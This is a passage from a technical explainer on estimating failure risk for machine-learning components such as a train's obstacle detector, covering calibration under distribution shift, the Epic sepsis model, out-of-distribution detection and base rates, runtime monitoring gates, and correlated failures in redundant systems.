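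### Image classifiers on altered photographs

The best-known early study of calibration under changed conditions is by Ovadia and colleagues (2019). *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) summarises their finding that temperature scaling worked on familiar data but often failed under even moderate shift. Researchers have since tested newer models and found more complicated results.

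Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared three older image classifiers with three more recent ones (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT) on ImageNet photographs and 97 shifted versions of the dataset. In 95 of these versions, software had added one of 19 kinds of damage, such as fog, snow or blur, at one of five severities. One of the other two contained newly collected photographs, and the other contained photographs chosen because an older network got them wrong.

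The more recent models were underconfident on ordinary photographs, whereas Guo and colleagues had found overconfidence in 2017. ConvNeXt was right more often than an older model (86.2% versus 81.8%) but had a higher ECE (0.094 versus 0.038). Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016.

As the damage became more severe, the older models' ECE rose and the more recent models' ECE fell. Shift tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy, so a model that starts out overconfident becomes worse calibrated, while one that starts out underconfident first becomes better calibrated. Recalibration on clean photographs removes that initial underconfidence. At the two highest severities, every recalibration method that Hekler and colleagues tried left EVA worse calibrated than no recalibration did. Temperature scaling raised its ECE by 0.018 at severity 4 and by 0.034 at severity 5. Recalibration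 also worsened ConvNeXt's calibration on the photographs chosen for their difficulty, although it improved it on the newly collected ones.

In a risk calculation, underconfidence is usually safer than overconfidence. An engineer who recalibrates the train's underconfident detector on clear summer days makes its scores more accurate for those conditions, but may remove a safety margin that would have helped in fog.

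The more recent models may not resist shift as well on a railway as they do on ImageNet. Hekler and colleagues retrained several models on four medical datasets, which are smaller and have fewer classes than ImageNet. When they degraded the images in the skin-lesion dataset, calibration error rose with classification error for every model, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. The researchers suggest that the newer models' advantage on ImageNet came from earlier training on huge numbers of similar photographs. Few railways have a comparable number of photographs of obstacles on the track.

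### Realistic shifts and what helped

Artificial damage may not resemble the changes that models meet in use. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, therefore trained 420 models on eight tasks with more realistic shifts. They tested mammogram classifiers on other scanners, tissue classifiers on slides from hospitals with other staining methods, and wildlife classifiers on cameras in other places. Three measures made the scores more reliable under shift:

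- **Starting from a foundation model.** Models that began with the weights of a large pretrained network were better calibrated than models trained from scratch. A further test attributed this to the pretraining and not to the networks' size.
- **Averaging several models.** Ensembles of three models were better calibrated than their members. The best results under shift came from recalibrating each member before averaging.
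- **Adding unrelated pictures to the calibration set.** For single models, it helped to mix in photographs of textures, about 10% as many as the ordinary calibration pictures, and to label each one as equally likely to belong to any class.

With temperature scaling, adding pictures of textures to the calibration data can improve a mammogram classifier's calibration under shift. Low confidence on these pictures improves the fit, so the fitted temperature is higher, which lowers the scores on every input. Most models are overconfident under shift, so the lower scores are usually closer to the model's actual accuracy.

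On five of the eight tasks, Roschewitz and colleagues found that better calibration under shift came with worse calibration on familiar pictures. Using the unrelated pictures also often made ensembles less well calibrated, even under shift. An engineer who uses this method is in effect choosing a general level of caution, because the same temperature applies to pictures from the old scanner and from a new one. Methods that adjust the temperature for each picture had mixed results, and the most elaborate one did no better than plain temperature scaling when both used the unrelated pictures.

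### Car sensors and satellite images

Obstacle detection on a train is closer to 3D object detection for cars, where a model has to find each object as well as name it. In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) tested one camera-based detector and one based on lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. They recalibrated both on ordinary city driving, then applied ten kinds of simulated sensor corruption at three severities. The table shows the average gap between the score of a reported object and the share of reports with that score that were correct. Ordinary recalibration is isotonic regression, which fits a rising step curve from scores to observed frequencies, separately for each class.

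| | Camera, ordinary data | Camera, corrupted | Lidar, ordinary data | Lidar, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 8.6% | 13.0% | 15.5% | 22.5% |
| Ordinary recalibration | 3.0% | 7.4% | 1.9% | 7.1% |
| Recalibration that uses familiarity | 3.0% | 7.2% | 1.8% | 6.9% |

Recalibration still reduced the error on corrupted data, unlike in EVA's case, but the remaining error was two and a half times as large as on ordinary data for the camera and almost four times as large for the lidar. Beemelmanns and colleagues' own method, in the last row, also considers how closely each detected object resembles the training data. It improved little on ordinary recalibration here, but when they recalibrated the camera detector in Boston and tested it in Singapore, its error was 3.6%, compared with 5.1% for ordinary recalibration.

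These figures cover only the objects that a detector reported. A pedestrian the detector missed completely has no score and is not included in the average. The fault tree requires the share of real obstacles that the detector fails to report, and that share cannot be calculated from these figures, even if the calibration error is zero.

Satellite images gave a much worse result. Lehmann and colleagues trained a simple classifier on top of each of 16 pretrained networks, which they left unchanged. On clean images from four datasets, the average accuracy was 84% and the expected calibration error (ECE) was below 0.04. With simulated cloud, accuracy fell to 34% at the third of five severities and to 15% at the fifth, and almost all the models became overconfident. Temperature scaling did not reduce the error, because the researchers had fitted the temperature to 400 clean images. At the third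 severity, the ECE for networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images was 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after it. Networks pretrained on ordinary photographs did better, but their ECE also rose slightly, from 0.241 to 0.251.

A more cautious type of classifier, based on a Gaussian process, roughly halved the error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images, from about 0.036 to 0.108. Roschewitz and colleagues found the same trade-off. A user also could not have picked a robust model in advance, because the ranking of the 16 networks by ECE on clean images was almost no help in predicting their ranking under cloud. The corruptions were simulated and nobody retrained the networks themselves, so a fully retrained model might behave differently. Motion blur was also much less harmful than cloud or sensor noise. Still, every one of these models would have done well on a calibration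 test that used clean images.

### A sepsis score in hospitals

In 2018 the software company Epic Systems released a model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from hospital records. Its adoption by hundreds of US hospitals is one of the best-documented cases of people relying on a score in new settings. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis.

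The study reported that the model was poorly calibrated and ranked patients poorly. It measured ranking by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a random patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient without it. Random guessing would give 0.5, and the model achieved 0.63. According to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, while outside studies with 922,754 cases gave a combined 0.65.

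At an alert threshold of 6 on its 0-to-100 scale, the model flagged 6,971 stays and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis. About 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis, compared with 5% of the others. Recalibration could correct the risk assigned to each score but could not improve how well the scores rank patients by risk.

At least two kinds of shift may have contributed. First, the hospital's patients differed from those on whom Epic had developed the model. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later study across several hospitals, which found that the model performed worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. Second, the definition of sepsis differed. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a researcher says that Epic's analysis was not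 wrong but defined sepsis using billing codes, which the Michigan team considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The published results do not show how much each shift contributed to the gap.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems that had all made this adjustment. It ranked patients by risk much better than the first version, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92. But the same score still indicated different risks in different health systems. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one system needed a threshold of 14 and another needed 37. In Portland, 26% of patients who reached a score of 29 had sepsis, while in Cleveland only 20% of those who reached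 35 did. Sepsis was more than three times as common among the Portland patients, so label shift would explain part of this difference. Wong and colleagues advise each health system to validate the model locally.

### What monitoring can detect, and how late

Engineers can detect some input changes quickly after deployment. The railway, for example, knows its new timetable before the first night train runs. Unplanned changes are harder to find, and many are harmless. Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, give the example of a classifier that separates two classes along a line. If its training data all lay close to the boundary, inputs far from the boundary are new but easy to classify. If its training data all lay far from the boundary, inputs near it are also new, but the classifier is less accurate on them. An alarm that measures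 only how much the inputs have changed could go off in both cases.

Watching the model's own scores is even less reliable. On the night trains, the average score stays at 0.99 while the miss rate more than triples. Lehmann and colleagues found that setting aside the least confident 10% of outputs improved accuracy on the rest when images were clean, but the benefit fell to zero as image corruption became more severe.

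Detecting a higher error rate directly requires labels, which may arrive late or depend on the model. The first Epic study used hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019, and HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) reported its publication in June 2021, about three years after the model's release. According to Wong and colleagues, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025. They also point out that an alert can prompt a doctor to place orders for antibiotics and cultures, which were part of their definition of sepsis. The alert may therefore help produce the label that makes it count as correct, and they say this problem has no standard solution.

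On the train, the second safeguard supplies some of the labels. When it detects an obstacle that the camera missed, engineers can record the camera's error. If both miss the obstacle, there may be no record until the train hits something, so the joint failures represented by the AND gate are the hardest to count.

Even with perfect records, it takes time to detect a change in the miss rate. Suppose engineers review the camera after every 300 encounters and investigate if it has missed seven or more. At the old miss rate of 1%, they would expect 3 misses and would investigate needlessly after about 3% of reviews. At the new rate of 3.5%, they would expect 10.5 misses and would notice the change about 90% of the time. At two encounters a day, each review takes five months. An equivalent review of a component that fails a hundred times less often would take 41 years.

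## Can an out-of-distribution score be converted into a probability?

Showing that the camera detector has become less accurate can take months of labelled encounters, but an out-of-distribution (OOD) score needs no labels and is available for every picture. If the train meets something new, such as a load of steel pipes on the track, the score should rise at once. An engineer might hope to read the score as the probability that the picture is novel (from a different distribution than the training data), or even as the probability that the camera detector is wrong.

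### Four common scores

OOD scores draw on a classifier's outputs, on its internal features or on a separate model of the inputs, as Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, explain. Some are adjusted so that a higher value always means a less familiar input:

| Score | Calculation | Meaning of a high value |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 1 minus the largest softmax score | The classifier is unsure which class to choose |
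| Energy | −ln(sum of e^logit over all classes) | The logits are low overall |
| Feature distance | Distance from the nearest class centre or training example | The features are unusual |
| Density | −ln(density under a model of the training inputs) | The model rates such inputs as rare |

With logits of 4 and 1, the largest softmax score is 0.95 and the first OOD score is 0.05. Even with perfect calibration, that 0.05 would be the chance that a familiar picture with these scores is mislabelled, not the chance that the picture is unfamiliar. The energy is −ln(54.6 + 2.7) = −4.05. If another network's logits were both 3 higher, its softmax scores would be the same, but its energy would be −7.05. The usual training loss depends only on the softmax scores, so it would be the same for both networks. Energy therefore has no fixed zero point, and a threshold that suits one network may not suit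 another.

Feature distance usually accounts for how much familiar inputs vary. Suppose a feature averages 10 for "clear track" pictures, with a standard deviation of 2. A picture with a value of 16 is three standard deviations from the average. If the feature follows a bell curve, only about 0.3% of familiar pictures are that far out. But this is the chance that a familiar picture would be that far out, and the engineer wants the chance that a picture that far out is familiar.

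A probability density is not a probability either. Its value depends on the units of measurement, so the density of a length is 100 times higher when expressed per metre than per centimetre.

### The base-rate problem

Bayes' rule converts a score into a probability of novelty:

P(novel | score) = π × p(score | novel) / [π × p(score | novel) + (1 − π) × p(score | familiar)],

where π is the share of inputs in use that are novel. Engineers can measure p(score | familiar) on ordinary test data, but they also need π and the distribution of scores on novel inputs. *DOODLER* (2021) tries to calculate such a probability from reconstruction error, the difference between an input and a network's attempt to reproduce it. It has to assume that novel inputs tend to have larger errors than familiar ones.

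In practice, an OOD detector compares the score with a threshold and flags the input if the score is higher. Suppose it flags 95% of novel inputs and 5% of familiar ones. Among 100,000 inputs, the results depend heavily on π:

| | 1 in 1,000 is novel | 1 in 20 is novel |
|---|---|---|
| Novel inputs | 100 | 5,000 |
| Novel inputs flagged | 95 | 4,750 |
| Familiar inputs flagged | 4,995 | 4,750 |
| Chance that a flagged input is novel | 1.9% | 50% |
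| Chance that an accepted input is novel | 0.005% | 0.28% |

The same flag from the same detector can mean a 1.9% or a 50% chance that an input is novel, depending on how common novel inputs are. Ignoring how common they are is known as the base-rate fallacy, and *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (2024) warns engineers who look for damage in images of structures about it.

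Benchmark results don't show how often a system will encounter novel inputs. AUROC, the most common metric, compares the scores of a random novel input and a random familiar one, so it stays the same whether novel inputs are common or rare. Hendrycks and Gimpel's *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), which introduced the maximum softmax baseline, cautions that AUROC is not ideal when the two kinds of input differ greatly in frequency.

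Other measures do include a frequency of novel inputs, but the researchers choose it. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) reports an error rate that treats novel and familiar inputs as equally likely. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) uses one novel input for every five familiar ones. At that ratio, 79% of the flags in the example above would be correct, but that figure would not apply to a railway where one input in 1,000 is novel.

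*Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) found a similar problem with detectors of AI-generated images. If 1% of images were AI-generated, only 13% of the alerts from an ensemble of detectors would be correct, compared with 57% for a single detector that had looked worse in the main comparison. The ensemble's false-alarm rate was 9.4 times the single detector's.

### Do the scores measure novelty?

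Knowing π is not enough to get a useful probability from a score if novel and familiar inputs have nearly the same scores. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that we should expect this when the scores come from a classifier trained only on familiar classes. Such scores measure whether the features are unusual or the classifier is unsure of the label, and a novel input doesn't necessarily cause either.

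A classifier learns the features that help it separate its own classes. One trained on cats and dogs may confidently mislabel an aeroplane that happens to have a feature it uses to tell cats from dogs, because its training didn't require it to distinguish either animal from anything else.

Li and colleagues tested this by training a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks. It correctly classified 95% of new pictures from these classes. Its features for pictures of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats. The AUROC for feature distance was 0.537, barely better than random guessing.

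For each of the ImageNet networks they also examined, they fitted a linear classifier to labelled features of both familiar and novel pictures, which a real detector would not have. Even this classifier could not fully separate the two on the harder datasets. Feature distance did worse, partly because it includes many irrelevant features. Keeping only the most useful feature directions raised its AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average, but finding them required examples of the novel pictures. Directions chosen for one collection of novel pictures could make the detector worse on another.

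Uncertainty about the label caused different mistakes. Some familiar photographs show several objects, so a classifier is rightly unsure which label to give. Scores based on its outputs separated these photographs from novel ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Classifiers also labelled many novel pictures confidently. Thresholds on such scores that accepted 95% of familiar pictures also accepted more than 60% of novel ones, averaged over 14 models and several datasets.

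Li and colleagues consider several remedies and find limits to each:

- **Training on outliers.** Researchers can train a classifier to be unsure about a sample of unrelated pictures. This improved detection on most benchmarks but reduced accuracy on altered pictures of familiar objects by more than 10%.
- **Adding an "anything else" class.** This worked when the novel pictures resembled the examples used to train the extra class. It failed on novel pictures that were closer to the familiar classes.
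- **Measuring uncertainty about the model.** Ensembles and Bayesian methods estimate how much a prediction could change with more training data. That uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulate, even though novel inputs still exist.
- **Using larger models.** Detection improved slowly with size. Even a very large model pretrained on internet-scale data had more than 5% error that no score based on its features could remove.

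Newer models have not solved the problem. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) tested 21 detection methods on several classifiers, using novel images found in ImageNet's validation set. With thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images, the best combination of method and classifier still accepted 64.4% of the novel ones. For the weakest classifier, even the best method accepted 80.2%.

The poor record of out-of-distribution detectors is partly due to faulty tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) examines a detector with an AUROC of 0.326 on scanned documents, far worse than guessing. The benchmark counted memos as novel although the model had trained on them, so the detector correctly scored them as familiar. After Balachandran removed the memos from training, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

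Balachandran presents this as complementary to Li and colleagues' critique, not as a rebuttal. In 19 corrected tests, a classifier given labelled examples of both kinds separated them with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector fitted only to familiar data matched it. The corrected result of 0.911 shows that OOD scores can work well for some novel classes, but given the critique, one cannot assume that they will work for a class nobody has tested.

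### The best possible score

If engineers knew the distributions of both familiar and novel inputs, they could calculate the best score directly. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* that this score is the likelihood ratio, an input's density among novel inputs divided by its density among familiar ones. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other score catches more novel inputs at the same false-alarm rate. Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, also defend the ratio as the principled choice and criticise using low density alone.

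In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and novel ones a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The values −2 and 2 are equally rare among familiar inputs, so a density score is the same for both. But the likelihood ratio, e^(2x − 2), is 7.4 at x = 2, which is strong evidence of novelty, and 0.0025 at x = −2, which is strong evidence against it.

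To convert the likelihood ratio into a probability, we first multiply it by the prior odds of novelty, π / (1 − π). The flag in the earlier example has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. With prior odds of 1 to 999, the odds of novelty after a flag are 19 to 999. That is a probability of 19 / 1,018, the same 1.9% as before.

Familiar data cannot supply either the ratio or the prior odds. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) study when an algorithm can learn to detect novel inputs from familiar examples alone. They call the task learnable if one algorithm, given enough examples, comes close to the best possible detector for every combination of familiar and novel distributions under consideration. They prove that no algorithm can do this if every combination is allowed.

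Two railway lines could have identical training pictures even though novel objects look like shadows on one line and like nothing in the training pictures on the other. The best detector for the first line might flag some shadow-like pictures, but the best detector for the second would accept them all. An algorithm cannot distinguish the two lines using only the training pictures.

Some impossibility results hold even when novel and familiar inputs never overlap. But Fang and colleagues also find conditions under which detection is learnable, and they expect it to work for images whose content and style clearly differ from the training data. They conclude that no single algorithm will work everywhere.

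Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider the earlier theory too pessimistic because detection works reasonably well in practice. Roughly, uniform learnability requires one amount of training data to suffice for every case, while non-uniform learnability lets the amount vary between cases. Several of the negative results become positive under the weaker, non-uniform requirement. This gives researchers reason to keep developing detectors, but an engineer who doesn't know which case applies still can't quantify the miss rate.

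### Novel inputs and wrong outputs

The fault tree needs the probability that the camera detector misses an obstacle. Even a reliable probability of novelty would not provide this, because the detector can recognise some novel obstacles and miss some familiar ones.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, show that there is no clear point at which inputs become out-of-distribution (OOD). When they brightened a set of test pictures in steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, 55% and 38%, but no particular step made the pictures OOD. Whether the classifier's answer is wrong is much clearer, and researchers can check it against labelled data.

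They then simulated a perfect OOD detector to see how many of the classifier's errors it would catch. In 27 test settings with two types of network, they used the known labels to reject every novel picture and accept every familiar one. When the novel pictures came from new classes, the detector missed more than 7% of the errors in most cases, and all the missed errors were on familiar pictures. When the novel pictures were altered versions of familiar ones, it missed a larger share and also rejected many altered pictures that the classifier had labelled correctly.

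Paplhám and colleagues compared the two goals for 14 methods of estimating uncertainty. They used a set of small pictures with about 50 human labels each, so they could estimate how much of a classifier's expected error was avoidable. The methods best at finding avoidable error were generally not the best at finding novel pictures. The correlation between the methods' rankings on the two goals was 0.18 for novel pictures similar to the familiar ones and 0.04 for very different ones. The correlations were higher, at 0.64 and 0.47, when the task was to estimate people's ages from photographs.

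A poor novelty detector can also reduce errors somewhat. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors on models that predict the properties of materials. The best family of detectors had an average AUROC of only 0.553, even when the researchers picked its best member for each test. Yet rejecting the predictions with the highest scores closed as much as 37% of the gap between rejecting at random and rejecting the worst predictions.

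### Using the detector as a gate

An OOD detector can enter a risk calculation as a component with measured error rates. It acts as a gate that accepts or flags each input, and a flag triggers a safe response such as slowing the train. An event tree, which starts from one event and branches forward through what can follow, shows the possible outcomes. In this example, 5% of obstacles are novel, and the camera misses 1% of familiar obstacles and 40% of novel ones:

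```
Obstacle on the track
├─ Familiar (95%)
│  ├─ Flagged (5%)     train slows down
│  └─ Accepted (95%)   camera misses 1%
└─ Novel (5%)
   ├─ Flagged (95%)    train slows down
   └─ Accepted (5%)    camera misses 40%
```

The risk that remains is the sum of the two paths on which the gate accepts an obstacle and the camera misses it:

residual risk = P(familiar, accepted, wrong) + P(novel, accepted, wrong).

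This is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.0090 + 0.0010, or 1.0%. Without the gate, the camera would miss 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 2.95% of obstacles. The score itself never enters the calculation, only how often it crosses the threshold. Each number needs its own evidence:

| Quantity | Data needed |
|---|---|
| Share of obstacles that are novel | Records of obstacles met in service, compared with the training data |
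| Acceptance rate for familiar obstacles | Familiar obstacles in the proportions met in service |
| Miss rate for accepted familiar obstacles | The camera's results on those that the gate accepted |
| Acceptance rate for novel obstacles | Novel obstacles of the kinds met in service |
| Miss rate for accepted novel obstacles | The camera's results on those that the gate accepted |

The calculation also assumes that the response to a flag always works. If it can fail, the tree needs another term, the probability of a flag times the probability that the response then fails. False flags are also a problem. A gate that checks one picture a second and flags 5% of familiar ones would produce 180 false flags an hour. Raising the threshold would reduce that number but let more novel obstacles through.

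### Which novel inputs did the test include?

The acceptance rate for novel obstacles is the hardest to support, because it is an average over the ones the engineers tested. A gate might flag every picture of a fallen crane and none of a grey tarpaulin. Its measured acceptance rate would then depend on the proportion of each in the test.

Research benchmarks are a poor guide to the mix of familiar and novel scenes on a railway. In *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Recalcati, Garcea and colleagues (2024) surveyed 63 papers and found that 87% used CIFAR-10, a collection of small, low-resolution pictures in ten classes. Many tests took their novel pictures from a very different collection, which makes the novel pictures easier to detect. When they built tests with novel scenes closer to the familiar ones, the detection methods ranked differently.

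A detector may also learn to recognise the collection a picture comes from. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) splits a reported improvement into a part that remains when the novel dataset changes and a part that doesn't. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) cites an earlier analysis in which VOS, a method for detecting novel objects, lost most of its advantage when the familiar and novel objects came from the same collection.

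If the gate accepted 64% of novel obstacles, as the best combination in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* did with novel images, the second term would rise from 0.0010 to 0.05 × 0.64 × 0.40 = 0.0128. The residual risk would be 2.2%, more than twice the earlier estimate.

The scores recorded in service won't necessarily show which kinds of novel obstacle the train is meeting. Jaziri and colleagues found that different kinds of novel picture received heavily overlapping scores. They also proved that, under mild conditions, different distributions of inputs can produce the same distribution of any single score.

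### When the gate and the classifier share features

The estimate of 2.2% still assumes that the camera misses 40% of the novel obstacles that the gate accepts, the same share that it misses among all novel obstacles. In the worst case, the gate would accept every novel obstacle that the camera misses. The second term would then be 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02, and the residual risk would be 2.9%, almost the same as without a gate.

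Something close to this can happen if the gate uses the classifier's own features. Suppose a grey tarpaulin produces the same features as an empty track. The classifier will confidently label it "clear track", because it computes its output from those features. A gate that measures feature distance will accept the image for the same reason. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes a related failure, in which an image looks valid and the output is confident, but the internal features needed for a sound prediction are missing. It proposes a separate check for those features.

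Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, measured how much different gates helped a model that finds runways in images taken during landing. One gate checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the intended limits. Another compared simple image properties, such as brightness and saturation, with those of the training images. A third examined the runway model's internal values. On 2,212 synthetic test images, they counted the share of all images that a gate accepted although the model was wrong, and the share that it rejected although the model was right:

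| Gate | Accepted but wrong | Rejected but right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% |
| Position and attitude | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Image properties | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Model's internal values | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% |

On these images, the gate that used the model's internal values was almost as effective as the other two and rejected far fewer correct outputs. It did much worse on deliberately damaged images. With the strongest random noise, the model was wrong on 81.6% of images, and this gate still accepted 76.9% of all images with a wrong output. The gate based on image properties rejected every image at that noise level. But with moderate frosted-glass blur, the model was wrong on 38.6% of images, and the image-property gate caught only about a sixth of those errors.

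Dario and colleagues conclude that the gates complement each other but reject too many correct outputs for safety-critical use. Their method is still suitable for a risk calculation because it counts wrong outputs that pass the gate and does not assume that the gate and the model fail independently. The results apply only to the mix of images they tested.

Engineers who have no representative novel obstacles can instead put an upper limit on the second term by assuming that the gate accepts every novel obstacle and the camera misses them all. The second term then equals π. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 independent encounters without a novel obstacle would show with 95% confidence that π is at most 1 in 1,000, provided that future traffic resembles the past. The second term could then add at most 0.1 percentage points to the residual risk.

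## How much does the answer change when components fail together?

An engineer can know two failure probabilities exactly and still not know how often both components fail on the same demand. The train's two detectors each miss 4% of obstacles, or 40 in every 1,000. They might miss the same 40 obstacles or two entirely different sets of 40, and testing each detector separately would give the same results in both cases.

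The Fréchet bounds, named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet, give the possible range:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ P(both fail) ≤ min(p₁, p₂).

The upper bound holds because two components can't fail together more often than the more reliable one fails. The lower bound is zero unless the two failure probabilities add up to more than 1, which never happens with components anyone would use for safety. For the two detectors, the range is 0 to 0.04, and the product, 0.0016, is near the bottom. If both detectors do worse in the same conditions, and no other factor makes one less likely to fail when the other fails, they will fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. The product is then a lower bound on the probability that both fail, so multiplying gives the most optimistic estimate possible.

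### The error correlation

A single number, the error correlation, fixes where in the range two components lie. Let X₁ be 1 if component 1 fails on a demand and 0 if it works, and define X₂ in the same way for component 2. The average of X₁ is p₁ and its variance is p₁(1 − p₁). The product X₁X₂ equals 1 only when both components fail, so its average is P(both fail), and the covariance of X₁ and X₂ is P(both fail) − p₁p₂. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the Pearson correlation ρ. Rearranging gives

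P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

For two components that each fail once in 1,000 demands:

| Error correlation ρ | P(both fail) | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
| 0.001 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 times |
| 0.01 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 11 times |
| 0.1 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 101 times |
| 0.6 | 6 × 10⁻⁴ | 600 times |
| 1 (the maximum) | 10⁻³ | 1,000 times |

A correlation of 0.01, which most fields would treat as zero, matters here because the second term is roughly ρp while the first is only p², so the second term is larger whenever ρ exceeds p. The relative effect of correlation grows as components become more reliable. If engineers cut both failure probabilities from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 and ρ stays at 0.01, the joint probability falls by a factor of 11 instead of 100.

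If two components have the same failure probability p and their failures have correlation ρ, the chance that the second fails given that the first has failed is p + ρ(1 − p). At ρ = 0.6, that is about 60%, even if each component rarely fails on its own.

The correlation between two components' failures depends on the mix of conditions they operate in. In the earlier day-and-night example, it was only 0.05, although the joint probability was four times the product of the two failure probabilities, and the new timetable changed it to 0.04. It also can't reach 1 unless the two failure probabilities are equal. With three components, knowing the correlation of every pair isn't enough to calculate how often all three fail together. Three components that each fail once in 1,000 demands can be uncorrelated in every pair and still all fail together once in a million demands, if the third fails whenever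 the other two do. If the three were fully independent, they would all fail together once in a billion demands.

### OR gates are much less sensitive

Adding the probabilities at an OR gate never understates the risk, however the failures are correlated. For two components that each fail once in 1,000 demands, the true value lies between 0.001 and 0.002, so the sum is at most double the true value. At an AND gate, multiplying the same two probabilities can give a result 1,000 times too low.

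The train's fault tree has both AND and OR gates. If we know nothing about how its parts fail together, the probability that the train doesn't stop for an obstacle could be anywhere from 0.0001 to 0.0401, compared with the 0.0017 calculated by multiplication. Almost all of that range comes from the AND gate that combines the two detectors.

An OR gate does not correct for inputs that are too low. For example, a system that follows the majority of three components fails if any two of them fail. Its fault tree is an OR gate over three AND gates, one for each pair of components. If the product at each AND gate is too small, the sum of the three is too small as well.

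### Why failures coincide

A common-cause failure is the failure of several components from one shared cause. Sometimes the cause is physical, such as a lost power supply or a fire. Because programs don't wear out or burn, computer scientists in the late 1970s hoped that separately written programs would fail independently. They proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write a program from the same specification and the system uses the output that most of the programs agree on.

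Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why separate work doesn't produce independent failures. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of programmers whose program would fail on x. Two programmers picked at random, who never speak to each other, both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over the inputs met in use, this gives

P(both fail) = average of θ² = p² + variance of θ,

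where p is the average of θ. The failures are independent only if the variance is zero, which means that every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time in one condition and 60% in another. If the condition is random, each coin lands tails half the time, but both do so with probability 0.5 × 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.26, not 0.25.

Correlated failures change the answer more when failures are rare. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, 98.98% of inputs cause no program to fail, and the hardest input causes only 10% of programs to fail. The average program fails on 2 in 10,000 inputs. The formula gives a joint failure rate of 6 in a million for two programs, about 145 times what independence predicts, although the error correlation is only 0.03. Keeping a majority vote's failure rate below one in a billion takes five programs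 under the independence model and seventeen under Eckhardt and Lee's.

Adding programs can make a majority vote less reliable. If more than half of all programmers would get some input wrong, adding programs makes the majority more likely to be wrong on that input. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the best number of programs was seven.

This argument applies to neural networks as well as to programmers. Training a network also draws one version from a large population of possible ones, and some pictures are hard for nearly all of them because the obstacle is small, dark or half hidden. Shared training data make joint failures more likely, because both networks lack examples of the same kinds of obstacle and learn the same labelling mistakes. Shared conditions have the same effect, since two detectors on one train run through the same fog. When different inputs are hard for the two components,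 the covariance from the day-and-night example replaces the variance, and it can be small or even negative.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

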